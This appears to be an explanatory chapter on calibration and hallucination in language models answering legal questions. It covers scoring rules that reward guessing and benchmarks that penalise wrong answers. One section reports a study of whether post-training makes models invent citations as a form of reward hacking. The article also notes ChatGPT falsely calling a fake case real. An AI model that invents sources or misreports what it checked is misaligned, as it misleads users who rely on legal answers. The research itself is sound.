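Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and her other forecasts match in the same way.

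To measure a model's calibration, researchers ask it many questions with known answers, group its answers by confidence and check how many in each group are right. These are made-up results for 1,000 legal questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 96 | 48% | 2 |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 500 | 375 | 75% | 15 |

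This model is overconfident, especially about the answers it is surest of. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is (200 × 2 + 300 × 10 + 500 × 15) / 1,000, or 10.9 percentage points.

A small calibration error does not make a model useful. This model got 65.1% of the questions right, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 65.1%, its calibration error would be zero, but a tenant still could not tell which answers were right. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same point about a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

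The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. They can ask the model for a percentage, count how often it repeats an answer, or use the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Token probabilities work well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but less well for written answers, because "email is enough" and "you need not sign by hand" state the same rule in different tokens. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration for pieces of information instead of tokens.

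OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Post-training can therefore make a model's confidence less informative even as it reduces false answers.

### Why facts seen once lead to invention

Pretraining pushes a model towards a kind of calibration. If the model gives too much probability to statements it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down lowers the loss, so training tends to correct the excess. Kalai and Vempala use this tendency to explain why a model trained on a corpus without errors still invents some facts.

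The argument starts with the old statistical problem of estimating how many new things the next sample will contain. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that have appeared exactly once so far. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of court cases, including 200 cases that are mentioned only once. Then about 20% of the case mentions in further text of the same kind should be of cases that don't appear in the corpus.

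A calibrated model imitates this pattern, so about 20% of the cases it mentions should also be new. But the model has no way to tell which unseen cases are real, and the possible combinations of names and numbers far outnumber the real ones. Nearly all its new cases will therefore be invented. In simplified form:

share invented ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections are small when the corpus is large and false possibilities greatly outnumber true ones. This version of the theory covers only text that a model writes without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

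That paper also connects writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Researchers can use any language model to sort statements by accepting as valid those to which it gives more than a certain probability. For a calibrated model, the error rate in writing is at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting. If nothing in the corpus helps a model distinguish real docket numbers from false ones, it will also make mistakes when it writes them.

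Under the formula, a badly calibrated model could have a lower rate of invention. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything. However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions, a model that produces statements from outside its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone does not solve this.

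Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, because most of these appear several times in catalogues, on authors' websites and elsewhere. The same should be true of famous court cases. A trial court ruling that no later court has cited is more likely to appear only once, so models may be more prone to inventing rulings of this kind. A model may still fail to store a reference that appears many times, because its capacity is limited.

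### Why tests encourage guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular tests. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for "I don't know". Developers want high scores on such tests, so they have a reason to train models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

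The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2 in its text, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

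| Chance of being right | No penalty | Cost of 1 (t = 0.5) | Cost of 3 (t = 0.75) | Cost of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong date for a famous judgment may do little damage, but a wrong appeal deadline could make someone lose the case. The researchers consider it impractical to estimate this harm for every question and user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them, and they want to add these thresholds to the tests developers already use.

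### Calibration to the text and to the world

The scoring rule does not help when a model is confident for a bad reason. In the earlier example, 320 of 400 pages asserted the driving curfew, so the model gave it a probability of 80%. With a threshold of 0.75, answering has an expected gain of 0.2 points at that probability. The model therefore answers that there is a curfew, and it loses 3 points because the claim is false.

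This model is calibrated to the text, because its probabilities match how often its training pages make each claim. It would be calibrated to the world if about 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence were true. Kalai and Vempala's theory concerns calibration to the text, and connects it with truth by assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods. Das and Srivastava point out that this framework has "no *semantic* notion of truth", because it counts any statement that the source of the text can produce as a fact, including the claim about the curfew.

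Developers can measure a model's calibration by checking its answers against current law, but a good overall result can hide poor calibration on some kinds of question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. Of these, 85 concern rules that have not changed for years, and it gets 79 right. The other 15 concern recently amended rules, and it gets one right. The model looks perfectly calibrated because it got 80 of the 100 questions right, yet it was wrong about nearly all the amended rules. Developers would need to measure calibration separately for recent amendments and for subjects with few reliable web pages.

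Repeated sampling can expose an invented falsehood but may miss a copied one. When researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If a model spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates, any two answers would have a 1 in 365 chance of matching.

If a model instead gives the curfew an 80% probability, five independent answers would all assert it 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and at least three would assert it 94% of the time. Software that took the most common of five answers would therefore repeat the false rule more often than software that asked once.

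### Consistency across related questions

A model may give the same correct answer every time and still be easily misled. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For instance, a model that had correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union switched to Jacob Palis after other AI agents agreed on that name.

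The researchers then tested whether related questions could help predict which answers a model would keep when challenged. They wrote about eight related questions for each main question and scored how often a model got both the main question and the related ones right. In one test, simulated agents tried to mislead Qwen3 about facts it had consistently answered correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70.8% for the 35% of facts with the lowest scores and to 82.4% for the 35% with the highest. For three other models, the gap between these two groups was about 10 or 11 percentage points.

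Asking the models to reconsider their answers usually helped. Telling them to reason step by step was less reliable and sometimes made them easier to mislead.

Xu and colleagues studied only correct answers to questions whose answers do not change over time, so their results do not show how the method would work on amended law or copied falsehoods. A repealed rule may have years of consistent guidance written about its forms, fees and exceptions, and a model that learned all of it could do well on the related questions. Some related questions could still expose a false claim. For example, a model that says the curfew is a federal rule might also correctly answer that Australia's states make the road rules.

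Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep its answers when the surrounding text changed. On 100 newly taught facts, its accuracy under pressure averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative. They warn that such training could also make a model keep a wrong answer despite correct evidence. This could be harmful in law, where the text that contradicts the model's answer may be the amended statute.

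### Post-training and fake citations

A citation makes an answer look reliable, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training encourages models to invent citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Here the measure would be whether an answer appears to have sources.

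Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods before querying any model. The test had 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real but obscure ones, and 100 had no correct citation. Twelve versions of openly available models answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. The versions came from three model families, each at four stages from the end of pretraining to the finished model.

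The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation under two of the prompts.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After some or all post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The request for citations raised the rate in one group and lowered it in the other, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points overall and 42.5 points for case law. Longer answers do not explain this, since the rate was about 45% when the prompt asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning citations.

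The pretrained models had low rates of invented citations because they seldom cited anything. The pretrained version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, and the finished version in 76.3%. Naboulsi later added three more models, including Qwen2.5-72B, which had only been pretrained. It invented citations in 47.8% of its answers to the neutral prompt and 71.7% when asked for sources. With the new models included, the overall difference between pretrained and finished models was still 41.5 percentage points.

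Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase invented citations most for obscure works, where a model is unlikely to remember the real citation. But with all 15 models, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Most of the increase also appeared in the first stage of post-training, when models imitate example answers, before developers train them on preferences or rewards. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow the instruction to cite sources even when they have none. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

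In another experiment, a simple scoring program that used only surface features, such as the number and format of citations, scored the finished models' answers higher in 86% of pairs. This advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A developer who rewarded citations without checking them would therefore favour models that cite more, including those that invent more citations, and could make the problem worse.

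The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge did much of the checking. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi checked by hand, the checking system found 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of the citations it marked as invented were in fact invented. The judge could not search the case-law database, so it may have accepted real case names with false reporter numbers. The models tested had 8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and none was a closed commercial model, so the rates do not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

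A model's activations may indicate that a citation is invented even when its answer does not. Naboulsi trained a linear probe on the activations of a small model, Tülu 3 8B, as it processed its own citations. Given one real and one invented citation from new questions, the probe would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Software could use the citation probe to flag doubtful case names, but because the probe learned to recognise citations the model had invented, it might miss false ones copied from training text.

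### Tests that penalise wrong answers

At least one large test now scores abstention roughly as Kalai and colleagues recommend, and treats law as a separate subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, which models answer without documents or web search. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and a partial answer or an abstention earns 0. The final score runs from −100 to 100.

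When the test began in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36%, but by the test's definitions, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% and Claude to about 31%. Claude came first overall, with a score of 4.8, and also led in law. GPT-5's figures work out to a score of about −10.

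Models have improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, drops the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but scores 46. The published figures imply that Gemini gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and Claude about 68% right and 22% wrong.

The scores depend heavily on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the same answers would give Gemini about 45 and Claude about 2. That comparison may be unfair to Claude, because the models are instructed to admit when they do not know but are not told of any penalty. Claude might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had included the 3-point penalty.

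Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, presents the law results as a colour chart that ranks models. The test also measures only part of what a person needs from a legal answer. One sample question is about which Arkansas county contained the farm in a 1963 case, which is a fact about the case rather than a rule of law. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025, so the test covered little about recent amendments.

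The company also runs a test of practical legal work, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### What a useful warning would contain

Jackson and colleagues had to rewrite questions that were too vague to have one answer. For example, they changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. People who ask chatbots about the law often leave out details like the court and year, and a model's low confidence may result from these omissions.

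A percentage would not help users decide what to do next, because it doesn't show why the model is unsure. "70% sure" could mean that the model lacks the user's location, that the rule may have changed, or that only one website mentions the rule. If the location is missing and someone asks "Can I object by email?", the chatbot should ask which country they live in instead of guessing the most common rule.

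Once the chatbot has the location, it can state the jurisdiction, the date and the source it checked. It could tell the German tenant that an email has been enough in Germany since 1 January 2025, and that it read the current section of the civil code on the day it answered. An Austrian reader would see that the answer might not apply, and someone who found it two years later would know to check again. If the chatbot had found the rule only on a landlord's blog from 2023, it should give that source and date instead.

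These details could also help readers spot copied falsehoods, which a confidence score may miss. A driver who reads that the curfew appears only on GK Spatios, and that the system found no such rule in Western Australia's road rules, has good reason to doubt the curfew. Showing the driver only "80% sure" would make it look more credible.

Uncertainty in the law is different from uncertainty in the model. If two appeals courts disagree and the Supreme Court has not ruled, a model can be almost certain that the question is open. The answer should then describe the disagreement and identify which court covers the user's area. Giving one side's rule with 50% confidence would hide the fact that the question is open.

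The software should take the source and date from its own record of the documents it fetched, because a model can falsely claim to have checked a source as easily as it can invent a case, as ChatGPT did when it described the fake case *Varghese* as real. If the software fetched nothing, it should state in the answer that it checked no source.

Putting the same warning under every answer would probably have little effect, since people in the British government's user research skipped past banners on withdrawn pages. None of the studies described here tested whether naming the place, date and source works better. Researchers could test this by giving tenants the same wrong answer with those details, with a confidence percentage or with no warning, and counting how many look up the rule before acting.
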